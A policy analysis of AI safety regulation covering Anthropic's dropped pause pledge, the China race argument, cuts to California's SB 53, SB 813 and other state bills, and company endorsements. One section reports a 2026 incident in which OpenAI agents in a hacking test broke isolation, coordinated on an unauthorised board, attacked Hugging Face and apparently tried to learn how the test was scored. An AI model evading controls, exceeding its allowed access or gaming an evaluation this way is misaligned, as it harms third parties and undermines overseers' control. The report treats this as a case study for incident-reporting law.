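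In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the research blog of the think tank GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the old pledge was never absolute. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if others did not keep up. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding. They were less worried than others about its removal, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

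The change is limited evidence that, without a law, companies drop promises that put them at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic (2026) dropped the pledge in anticipation of pressure from careless rivals, and wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It also gave reasons that had little to do with competition. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and no company could yet achieve the highest level of security that Anthropic might need.

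Less demanding commitments fared better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that now have them. Anthropic also kept the safeguards it was already using, but gave up promises about the future that might have been much more burdensome.

The episode is also a test of the claim that laws like SB 53 prevent backsliding. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped the pledge, and it didn't stop the company. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the Responsible Scaling Policy is still voluntary, and Anthropic had revised it three more times by 26 May. A law would have to require the pause itself to hold a developer to it. The release ban in the RAISE Act came closest to this, but Governor Hochul had it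 removed.

Williams and Freund argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing for stronger rules, and they thought its efforts "lag behind what its own logic suggests". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had said that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". That may be a good reason not to plan around a strong law, but it doesn't justify asking for a weak one. Williams and Freund were writing in early 2026, before Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

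They also describe a problem with Anthropic's old policy that a law could repeat. The policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a higher danger threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards. A law that let developers assess their own models would give them the same incentive, and independent evaluation is the natural remedy.

### The argument about China

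Opponents of AI laws use the race to argue the opposite. An American law doesn't change the choices of a developer in China. If American firms have to test and Chinese firms skip testing, the Americans get 2 and the Chinese get 8.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, collects examples of this argument. Vice President JD Vance warned in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their militaries. A month later, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks the argument rests on three assumptions, and he rejects all of them:

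1. A burst of speed creates a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly for this, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
2. Rules slow innovation down. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness.
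3. The country that moves faster is safer. He replies that models without safeguards give everyone better tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and may eventually lead to systems that nobody can control.

The first reply can support either side. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). A country gains little by giving up safety for such a short lead, but a year's delay could erase the lead entirely. Abiri's second reply relies heavily on evidence from other industries, which may not apply to a rule that holds back a frontier model. The third reply is the most important, and it depends on how dangerous the models are, which the two sides dispute.

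Most of this dispute hardly matters for the amended state bills, because writing a safety framework and reporting incidents takes staff time but is unlikely to delay a developer by months. The argument is stronger against a ban on releases or a limit on the speed of development. A company that wants such a rule needs some answer to the argument, such as an international agreement.

### Calls to slow down together

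In September 2026, executives began to ask openly for coordination. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced their support soon after Amodei's essay on slowing down together. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking Washington to back international work on tools for slowing frontier development.

These statements are good evidence that the leaders of rival companies believe they face a collective action problem, but weaker evidence that the companies want to be bound by rules. The letter called for tools to be developed but didn't commit anyone to using them. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In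 his model, it doesn't slow the race at all, because each developer still gains as much as before from going faster.

Companies may have a legitimate reason to ask the government for a rule instead of agreeing on one among themselves, because a statute would remove much of the antitrust risk. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from colluding against their customers, and David Sacks had already accused Amodei of trying to form a cartel.

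A shared rule wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. Gan's common rule shows how this could happen, because it sets the pace that gives the developers the highest joint payoff. That payoff excludes what customers lose by waiting longer for better models and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

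## What the amendments to California's SB 53 removed

SB 53 can ease competitive pressure only through the clauses that remained after the September 2025 amendments. Those amendments removed some clauses that created needless work for developers and some that protected the public. Cuts mostly of the first kind would be expected if the repair view is right. If the watering-down claim is right, the deleted clauses should have protected the public, and companies should have asked for their removal. Few of the cuts match what Anthropic had requested in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047.

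### A stricter bill in July

SB 53 became stricter before legislators weakened it. The text before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 16 July 2025 required no audits and didn't specify the size of the fine. Wiener agreed to add annual independent audits and specific penalties. He also agreed to limit the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure Anthropic had used in a transparency proposal on 7 July.

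Wiener accepted two other duties that month. Developers would have had to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed certain danger thresholds they had set themselves, and to disclose whether they could fully shut a model down. Neither duty is in the enacted law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

San Francisco Public Press reported that the bill came out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 29 August with an amendment that weakened it, and that the larger rewrite followed on 5 September. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, said the changes resulted from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had provided technical assistance and Wiener had talked with TechNet. When the newspaper asked who was involved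 in individual edits, Wiener's office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions."

The public record therefore shows who took part but not who asked for which cut. Legislators had added some of the deleted clauses only seven weeks earlier, so the loss is smaller when the final law is compared with the text from early July than with the text from late July.

### The main cuts

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 changes in its September analysis. The table covers the six that matter most to the dispute. The two middle columns are interpretations, and the last column compares each change with Anthropic's 2024 letter.

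| Change in September 2025 | What developers saved | What the public lost | Did Anthropic request it in July 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped annual independent audits from 2030 | Fees, staff time and access for outsiders | A regular check that developers keep their own frameworks | No |
| Raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million | Mid-sized developers avoid most duties and all of the act's fines | Safety frameworks from those developers | Partly: it wanted an agency to be able to raise SB 1047's size threshold |
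| Cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million | Up to $9 million per violation | Deterrence | No |
| Limited most reportable incidents to those that cause death or injury | Fewer reports | Early warnings | No |
| Removed contractors from whistleblower protection | Less risk that outside staff disclose problems | Protected reports from outside testers | Yes |
| Made assessments of internally used models confidential | Bad publicity and possible leaks | Outside scrutiny of unreleased models | No |

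Two other parts of the law resemble requests in the 2024 letter. Anthropic had wanted 15 days to report an incident, which SB 53 allows, but that deadline was already in the July text. It had also wanted to exclude US military and intelligence operations from the harms that SB 1047 covered. The September amendments to SB 53 exclude any lawful activity of the federal government.

This comparison is weak evidence about what Anthropic wanted in 2025. The company may have made different requests in private, and its objections to SB 1047 couldn't cover clauses that only appeared in SB 53. But the comparison does mean that critics can't use the 2024 letter to blame Anthropic for most of the cuts.

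### Audits and fines

The amendments removed a requirement that an auditor check each year whether a developer was following its own safety protocol. The committee had delayed this requirement until 2030 to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. Removing it therefore makes no difference to compliance in 2026, and critics who blame current problems on the missing audits are mistaken.

The deletion still removed protection, because no outsider has a right to check whether a large developer complies with its own framework. The enacted text requires compliance and allows fines for violations, but the Attorney General will usually need a whistleblower, a leak or a public mistake to discover one. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk and how far outside evaluators were involved in testing each new model, but it could meet both duties by saying that it used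 none.

The best argument for dropping the audits is that the science of testing models is immature, so an auditor might check paperwork without learning whether a model is safe. But the four-year delay already dealt with much of this problem, and legislators could have postponed the audits again. Governor Newsom's expert group had also recommended independent assessment, because it thought developers alone could not adequately understand the risks of their technology. An Illinois bill later included audits.

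SB 53 fines a large developer up to $1 million for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement about risk, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. San Francisco Public Press divided that maximum by 50 casualties and got $20,000 per life, but the act doesn't fine a company for causing a catastrophe. It also leaves existing rights to sue in place, so victims could still seek damages under other laws.

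The fine can be understood as a penalty for concealment. A company that hides an embarrassing incident now risks a fine of up to $1 million for that violation, compared with up to $10 million before the amendments. Fines for separate violations can add up, and the Attorney General can seek them even if no one has been harmed.

SB 53 lacks the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic proposed in 2024. The July text didn't include it either, so the September amendments didn't remove it.

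### Who and what the law covers

San Francisco Public Press counted five companies above both the revenue and computing thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Raising the revenue threshold helped only developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, which are potential competitors of those five. This is further evidence against the entry-barrier claim.

The rewrite also broadened the law. Under the July version, a developer with less than $100 million in revenue would have had no duties. The enacted text requires every frontier developer to publish a basic report on each new model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The report is undemanding, since it covers matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so the act sets no fine for small ones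 that ignore these duties.

The reduction in the number of models covered may matter more. The July text covered all of a large developer's foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data), although the developer could exclude those that posed no material catastrophic risk if it explained how it chose them. The final law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That spares developers paperwork on many harmless products. But Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because smaller models might be just as dangerous, and this amendment made SB 53 do less to address that objection.

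The July text let the Attorney General redefine which developers were covered, and the amendments removed that power. Instead, the Department of Technology will send the legislature recommendations every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and legislators will have to pass a new law to act on them. The state therefore can't adjust the threshold quickly if it becomes outdated.

### A narrower idea of catastrophe

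Some of the most important cuts were to the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines what a developer's framework has to address. The July definition included a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted definition covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight.

If a criminal group used a model to find weaknesses in a power grid, then attacked the grid and did $2 billion of damage, the July definition would have covered this risk. Because people directed the attack, the enacted definition probably wouldn't cover it unless the model also evaded the control of its developer or user. Many developers address such misuse in their frameworks anyway, but the law doesn't seem to require it. The enacted definition still covers assistance with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, even if people are in charge.

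Legislators also removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct", so the harm now has to come from a single incident. A hundred thefts of $20 million each would total $2 billion, but a developer could argue that they were separate incidents and that none was catastrophic.

One amendment made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July text to more than 50 in the final law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, had questioned the higher figure at a hearing, telling Wiener that they both believed every life was sacred and that a hundred "seems like a lot," according to San Francisco Public Press.

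Several of the new exemptions take little protection away from the public. A fall in a company's share price no longer counts as property damage, which is sensible because share prices can fall by billions of dollars without anyone being physically harmed. The law also excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form. A developer no longer breaks the law by making a false statement if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. The repair view predicts changes like these.

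### Less detail and fewer protected witnesses

The July version of the bill would have required a developer's safety protocol to describe testing and safeguards "in specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments. The developer would also have had to publish its reasons for releasing any model whose release would pose a catastrophic risk. The enacted law requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" a list of topics, and to summarise its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model.

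This means developers don't have to publish details that could help attackers or competitors, although the July text already allowed them to redact such material. It also makes frameworks harder to compare and broken promises harder to prove. Skipping a named test clearly breaks a promise to run it before each release, but a developer that promised only a "risk-based approach" can defend almost any decision.

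The whistleblower clauses became narrower in two ways. The July text protected all employees of large developers and the outside organisations that help those developers assess or manage catastrophic risk. The enacted text gives special protection only to employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. The committee pointed out that outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) lost their protection.

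Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it mostly protects people who report violations of the law. The trade associations thought this was enough, because illegality is a clear standard and researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. Newsom's expert group disagreed, noting that releasing a model against a company's own safety policy might be dangerous without breaking any law. SB 53 now makes some breaches of a large developer's framework illegal, which weakens the group's example, but this change doesn't help an outside tester who thinks the framework itself is too weak.

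Legislators also moved assessments of internally used models out of public view. The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish these on their websites. Developers now send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. Confidentiality has a benefit, because an assessment may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. But legislators could have required a redacted public version, as they did for frameworks. The public now depends on the office to recognise problems from summaries that the developers wrote.

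### Where the companies stood

Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the rewrite. In its announcement, the company asked for more detail about tests and for rules that regulators could update, and warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. The rewrite had just weakened the bill in all three areas. Anthropic did not ask legislators to restore the audits, the larger fine or the broader definition of an incident.

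On the same day, Amodei told KQED that SB 53 could go even further. He said he had worried that the precise tests in SB 1047 would be too rigid and quickly go out of date. This explains why Anthropic preferred SB 53 to SB 1047, but not why it would prefer the September text of SB 53 to the July text, which didn't prescribe tests either.

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In a letter to Newsom, it said the state should treat a company as compliant if it followed federal or international frameworks, according to San Francisco Public Press. The enacted law allows this only for incident reporting, and only through federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as California's, and a developer that follows it will meet the state's reporting duties. Developers must still meet the state's requirements for their own frameworks and transparency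 reports.

The July text had no such clause. A Politico headline that KQED linked to also described the rewrite as having "apparent input from OpenAI" and others. Together, these suggest OpenAI influenced the bill without publicly supporting it, but they don't show which deletions, if any, it wanted.

Google had taken no public position by the time Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. Meta had launched a super PAC, a political spending group, to resist regulation.

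The trade associations' joint letter quotes the 5 September text, so it was written after the rewrite. The associations thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but kept their "oppose unless amended" position. Besides the complaints about fines and small developers, they wanted the bill to say that a developer isn't responsible for a model once unrelated companies have substantially modified it. They also called quarterly reports on internal use unnecessary and asked for more flexibility in the 15-day deadline. The September cuts didn't win the associations' support, but they may have mattered to Newsom, whose office took part in the discussions.

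### The Hugging Face breach as a test

An incident in July 2026 shows what the narrower reporting rule can miss. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

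METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents were taking part in a test of their hacking ability. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

The table applies both definitions to these facts. It is an interpretation, not a legal ruling, and it assumes that the agents ran on a model large enough for the law to cover and that nobody was physically hurt.

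| Type of incident | July 2025 text | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Possibly, if the agents reached protected weights | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, unless the damage exceeded $1 billion | No, unless the damage exceeded $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model | Probably, if the break-in damaged property or rights in it | No, because nobody was hurt |
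| A model deceiving its developer to escape controls | Yes, if the agents deceived OpenAI | Only if the deception also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The July text would probably have required a report. Agents escaped their isolation and attacked another company, which fits a natural meaning of "loss of control", a term neither text defines. Hugging Face presumably had to pay for an investigation and repairs. OpenAI could have argued that these costs were not damage to "rights in money or property", but that looks weak.

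Under the enacted law, the loss-of-control clause applies only if there is death or bodily injury. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists the incident types in the same terms, although it wrote before the attack.

The best argument that OpenAI still had to report relies on the deception clause. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but this test was for hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. Someone would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and that their conduct revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The higher risk is plausible, because hundreds of agents attacking an outside company without supervision is close to the kind of cyberattack the law describes. Deception is harder to show, because using an unauthorised message board evades monitoring but isn't necessarily deceptive.

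Either version would have given OpenAI 15 days from discovery, so a report would have been due on 4 August. It would have contained only a short statement of what happened and why it qualified, much less than OpenAI and METR later published voluntarily. The July definition would have mattered more if OpenAI had chosen to say nothing and Hugging Face had never noticed the attack.

### Checking compliance since January 2026

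Outsiders can check compliance with only some of the duties in SB 53. They can see whether a large developer has published a framework, whether it explains a material change to it within 30 days, and whether a transparency report accompanies each new model. A developer may include that report in a system card, a document many companies already publish about a model's abilities and risks.

These duties don't cover a company's voluntary promises, such as the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. If Anthropic had put that pledge in the framework it uses to comply with SB 53, it could still have dropped it, as long as it published the revised framework with a justification.

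Incident reports are confidential. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries that are anonymous and combine the cases. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Until then, a lack of news about incidents doesn't show that none occurred or that companies are failing to report them. Even the summaries may not reveal which developer had a problem.

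Anyone can accuse a developer of breaking its framework, but only the Attorney General can sue for a fine. Such a case would often depend on the meaning of wording that the developer chose. The removed audits would not have helped with this yet, but the removed public assessments of internally used models might have. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Under the July text, outside researchers could have read OpenAI's published assessment of the risks of using its models internally.

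## Whether company support decides if a bill becomes law

Whether California was right to drop the audits from SB 53 depends partly on whether Governor Newsom would have vetoed the bill with them included. If he would have, a law without audits may have been the best result available that year, but if not, the state gave them up unnecessarily.

A bill's author has to decide whether to make concessions without knowing how much company support will improve the bill's chances. Suppose a strict bill would give the public 100 units of protection and an amended version would give 40. If the amended version has a 90% chance of becoming law, its expected protection is 0.9 × 40 = 36 units, so the concessions are worthwhile only if the strict bill's chance is below 36%. That threshold is lower if the author can try again after a defeat, as Wiener did after the veto of SB 1047. It is higher if legislators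 can strengthen a mild law later.

Concessions to a company help a bill only if someone with the power to stop it cares what the company thinks.

### Seven bills compared

| Bill | Main amendments | Frontier developers | Trade associations | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Fewer fines before harm, no Frontier Model Division | Anthropic leaned in favour and Elon Musk of xAI supported it; OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it | Opposed | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 | Veto |
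| SB 53, California | No audits, smaller fines | Anthropic endorsed it in the final week | Oppose unless amended | Senate 37–0 on an early version | Law |
| RAISE Act, New York | No release ban, smaller fines | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it at signing | Tech:NYC wanted California's wording | Senate 58–1 on the amendments | Law |
| SB 813, California | No immunity for certified developers, no state commission | Anthropic supported it in August 2026, OpenAI on the day of signing | Opposed | Assembly 67–6, Senate 39–0 | Law |
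| AB 1405, California | Became a companion to SB 813 | Same as SB 813 | Opposed | Passed both houses | Law |
| HB 286, Utah | None reported | No position reported | No position reported | House committee, no dissent | Died in the Senate |
| SB 5, Connecticut | None reported | No position reported | Opposed, then asked for a veto | Passed both houses | Law |

The votes on SB 813 come from LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), which lists the final Senate vote as 39–0 in its roll call but 37–0 in its bill history. The early vote on SB 53 comes from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). Senators voted before Wiener added the audits, so that vote doesn't show whether a bill with audits could have passed.

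Trade associations opposed five of these bills, and four of the five became law. This suggests that their opposition isn't decisive, although legislators amended at least three of the four before they became law.

None of the recorded floor votes was close. The narrowest was the Assembly's vote on SB 1047, which got 48 votes, seven more than a bill needs there. Softening a bill doesn't reliably win votes, since the Senate's majority for SB 1047 shrank after the August amendments. If concessions got bills passed in California, they probably did so in the appropriations committees or the governor's office.

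### How SB 813 lost its immunity shield

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025. By March, the bill called for the Attorney General to choose private bodies to certify AI models as safe. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), people injured by a certified model could not have won damages unless the misconduct was intentional. Committee staff described a hypothetical company that noticed serious faults in certified self-driving software but sent its cars out anyway, and one of them killed a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held the company or the software's developer liable.

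Fathom, the bill's official sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers. Consumer groups opposed the bill because of the immunity. Trade associations also opposed it, and TechNet worried that the certifiers would leave out industry's views. No frontier developer filed a position for or against the bill, although the immunity would have been valuable to all of them. This is only modest evidence that developers were not behind the bill, because a company can lobby without filing a position.

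McNerney first agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, which an injured person could try to rebut. The Senate Appropriations Committee still held the bill in May 2025. In January 2026, he removed the presumption and proposed a state commission on AI standards instead. The same committee then passed the bill 5–2.

Of the seven cases, this looks most like a concession that let a stalled bill advance, but the change took a benefit away from developers. Cost may also have mattered. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) cites the appropriations committee's warning that the presumption could lead to more lawsuits and more complicated ones.

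McNerney also deleted the commission on 24 August. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI. The Assembly Appropriations Committee had expected the plan to cost tens of millions of dollars, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Either the objection or the cost could explain the deletion.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write rules for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations will independently evaluate the risks that AI models pose. Developers don't have to hire one. The organizations may charge the developers they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

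A small part of the original shield remains. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court must treat an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case if the audit was done under one of the standards the agency identifies. The Business Software Alliance, the only opponent that CalMatters lists on 30 August, feared that courts could come to expect these voluntary audits.

The late amendments may have reduced the opposition, since TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce had both been on the July list of opponents. The amendments may also have won votes. Even if the final Senate vote was 37–0, at least four of the seven senators who opposed the bill in January later voted for it, assuming the membership hadn't changed. But SB 813 had already received 31 votes in January, ten more than it needed. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face between the two votes, which could have changed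 some senators' minds without any amendment.

### Auditors before audits

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. Four trade associations, including TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce, opposed it. They called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and complained that the field lacked standards.

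The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) uses that letter to explain why California had never enacted an audit requirement for AI. Legislators removed audits from SB 53 and from SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, and both became law. An early version of AB 1064, a bill to restrict children's access to such chatbots, also required audits. Newsom vetoed that bill even though legislators had apparently removed the audits by then, so removing them doesn't guarantee a signature.

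An audit requirement doesn't prevent a bill from passing the legislature either. By 9 September 2026, legislators had passed SB 1119, another bill on children's use of companion chatbots, with such a requirement in it.

The new laws make the trade associations' objection testable. If qualified auditors exist by 2028 and the associations then accept mandatory audits, the shortage of auditors was probably a real concern, but if they object for a new reason, citing the shortage was more likely a way to delay. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". If she is right, California only postponed audits when it dropped them from SB 53.

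### Utah and Connecticut

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, wrote Utah's HB 286. The bill was close to the amended SB 53, with the same computing threshold, $500 million revenue threshold for the heaviest duties and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and to have a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

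A Utah House committee passed the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate.

The timing suggests that the letter stopped HB 286 but doesn't prove it, because senators may have had their own objections. If the letter did stop the bill, concessions to companies would not have saved it. Fiefia had started from terms similar to those Anthropic had endorsed in California, and the White House gave him nothing to negotiate over. He still won the Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote.

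The Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing on 4 March 2026, and on 7 May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill. It argued that the bill would fragment regulation, but Lamont signed it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The association may still have influenced the bill by winning changes to it between March and May.

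### Whom the authors bargained with

Sponsors of these bills mostly cite a governor when they explain their concessions. Gounardes did so for the RAISE Act, and Hochul's reported veto threat makes that bill the strongest case for cuts having been necessary to pass any law. Wiener's spokesman listed Newsom's office first among the participants in the SB 53 discussions.

McNerney has said less about what he traded. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework" and says it carries out a main recommendation of Newsom's expert panel. The announcement doesn't mention the immunity or the commission.

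A company's support may therefore matter mainly because it gives a governor political cover. Newsom could sign SB 53 and point out that a leading developer wanted it. But governors respond to other pressures too. SB 813 followed the advice of Newsom's own experts, and he signed it in the same week that news outlets were covering a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about catastrophe.

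### The timing of endorsements

A company's endorsement of a bill is better evidence of influence if it comes while the outcome is still in doubt. Suppose ten bills are pending and six will pass whatever companies do. If a company endorses those six once they are certain to pass, every bill it endorsed becomes law and the other four fail, even though its support changed nothing.

Anthropic sent its letter on SB 1047 early enough to affect the outcome, a week before the Assembly voted and while Newsom's decision was uncertain. Newsom vetoed the bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on a Monday, and NBC News' *Anthropic backs California bill that would mandate AI transparency measures* reported that the legislature had to vote by that Friday night. The endorsement came early enough to affect the vote, but after Newsom's office had helped shape the text.

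Anthropic endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 in August 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*, which credits Politico. Gizmodo also says that SB 813 creates a commission, but the signed text doesn't create one. In its letter on SB 813, Anthropic describes audits in almost the same words as a definition legislators added on 26 August, so it probably either wrote the letter in the four days before the vote or had seen a draft of the amendment.

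According to the letter, there is "more work to be done" before the law requires safeguards that outside experts have evaluated, which doesn't suggest that Anthropic wanted a voluntary system. In June, Amodei had called for mandatory third-party testing and a power to block the release of unsafe models. Anthropic accepted much less than it had publicly asked for, the opposite of what the watering-down claim implies. However, it also gave up nothing by supporting the bill.

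OpenAI's endorsement came too late to affect any legislator's vote. Newsom received SB 813 on 8 September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced OpenAI's support for both bills the next day, hours before Newsom signed them. He wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills it hadn't previously endorsed because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. That may well be true, but a company might also give this reason if it were endorsing the bills because it expected them to become law.

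Lehane also includes SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", but OpenAI supported it only after it had become law. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had asked California to add rules to the law. Someone who counted endorsements from companies' later statements would credit OpenAI with helping to pass a bill it hadn't yet endorsed.

Announcement dates can also make support look later than it was. A company may tell a governor privately in July that it would accept a bill but not announce this until September.

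### What better evidence would look like

Seven bills are too few for a firm conclusion, and they aren't independent of one another. Hochul took her wording from SB 53, Fiefia's bill used the same thresholds, and Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 together.

Encode, an AI safety group, filed a "support if amended" letter on SB 813 asking for legislative leaders to appoint some of the commission's members. Committee staff published the request in July and recorded that McNerney had agreed to it "in response to this concern". Encode was listed as a supporter by 30 August. This record is useful because it gives the request, the concession and the change of position in order, but it doesn't show that the bill needed Encode's support. McNerney had also removed the commission from the bill by then, so Encode must have had other reasons to keep supporting it.

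For company concessions, the equivalent evidence would be dated drafts showing who proposed each deletion, and notes from the governor's office. A veto threat written before an amendment would be especially useful because it would show what the governor was prepared to reject. The senators who changed their votes on SB 813 could say whether the amendments, Anthropic's letter or the Hugging Face attack persuaded them. Their answers would be more reliable if they had given them before the vote, when they had less reason to simplify their accounts.

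If informed observers had estimated a bill's chances the day before an endorsement and again the day after, the difference would also give a rough measure of how much the endorsement helped. The most informative cases would be bills whose sponsors refused a company's demands. If such bills usually became law anyway, the concessions in similar bills were probably unnecessary.

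## Bills on which the leading developers disagreed

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on two state bills, agreed on a third, and sent California different plans for stopping a dangerous model. If two companies face the same duties at a similar cost and only one supports the bill, something other than its text must partly explain their positions. Bills on which the companies disagreed are therefore better evidence of motive than bills both supported.

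The bills' costs were probably similar for Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies are above the size thresholds in the state laws, and Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of $900 billion, overtaking OpenAI for the first time. But the companies differ in their products, habits and reputations, so their disagreement over a bill doesn't by itself show why either took its position.

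### A liability shield in Illinois

Senator Bill Cunningham's SB 3444 would have protected developers in Illinois from liability for "critical harm". The definition was almost the same as in the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, with a minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Under the text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer generally had to meet three conditions to get this protection:

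1. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It published a safety framework and followed it before releasing the model.
3. It published a report when it released the model, summarising its risk assessments.

A developer that was careless but not reckless would have kept the protection. Suppose a developer misread its own test results, and terrorists then used its model to build a biological weapon that killed 200 people. The victims' families could not have won damages from the developer without proving recklessness. If the weapon had killed 99 people and done little other damage, the protection would not have applied.

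The bill required little of developers in return for the shield. A developer's framework had to include only a "high-level summary" of its tests and safeguards, and a developer that complied with a similar law in another state would automatically count as complying in Illinois. OpenAI and Anthropic already had to follow California's SB 53, so they might have received the shield without doing anything new.

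*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reported on 10 April, crediting Wired, that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to limit AI developers' liability. OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic announced its opposition the following week. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quoted Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's work with state and local governments, as saying that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This exaggerated the bill's protection, since developers would still have been liable for reckless conduct and for smaller disasters.

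Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish a safety and child protection plan. The bill would also have made them liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death.

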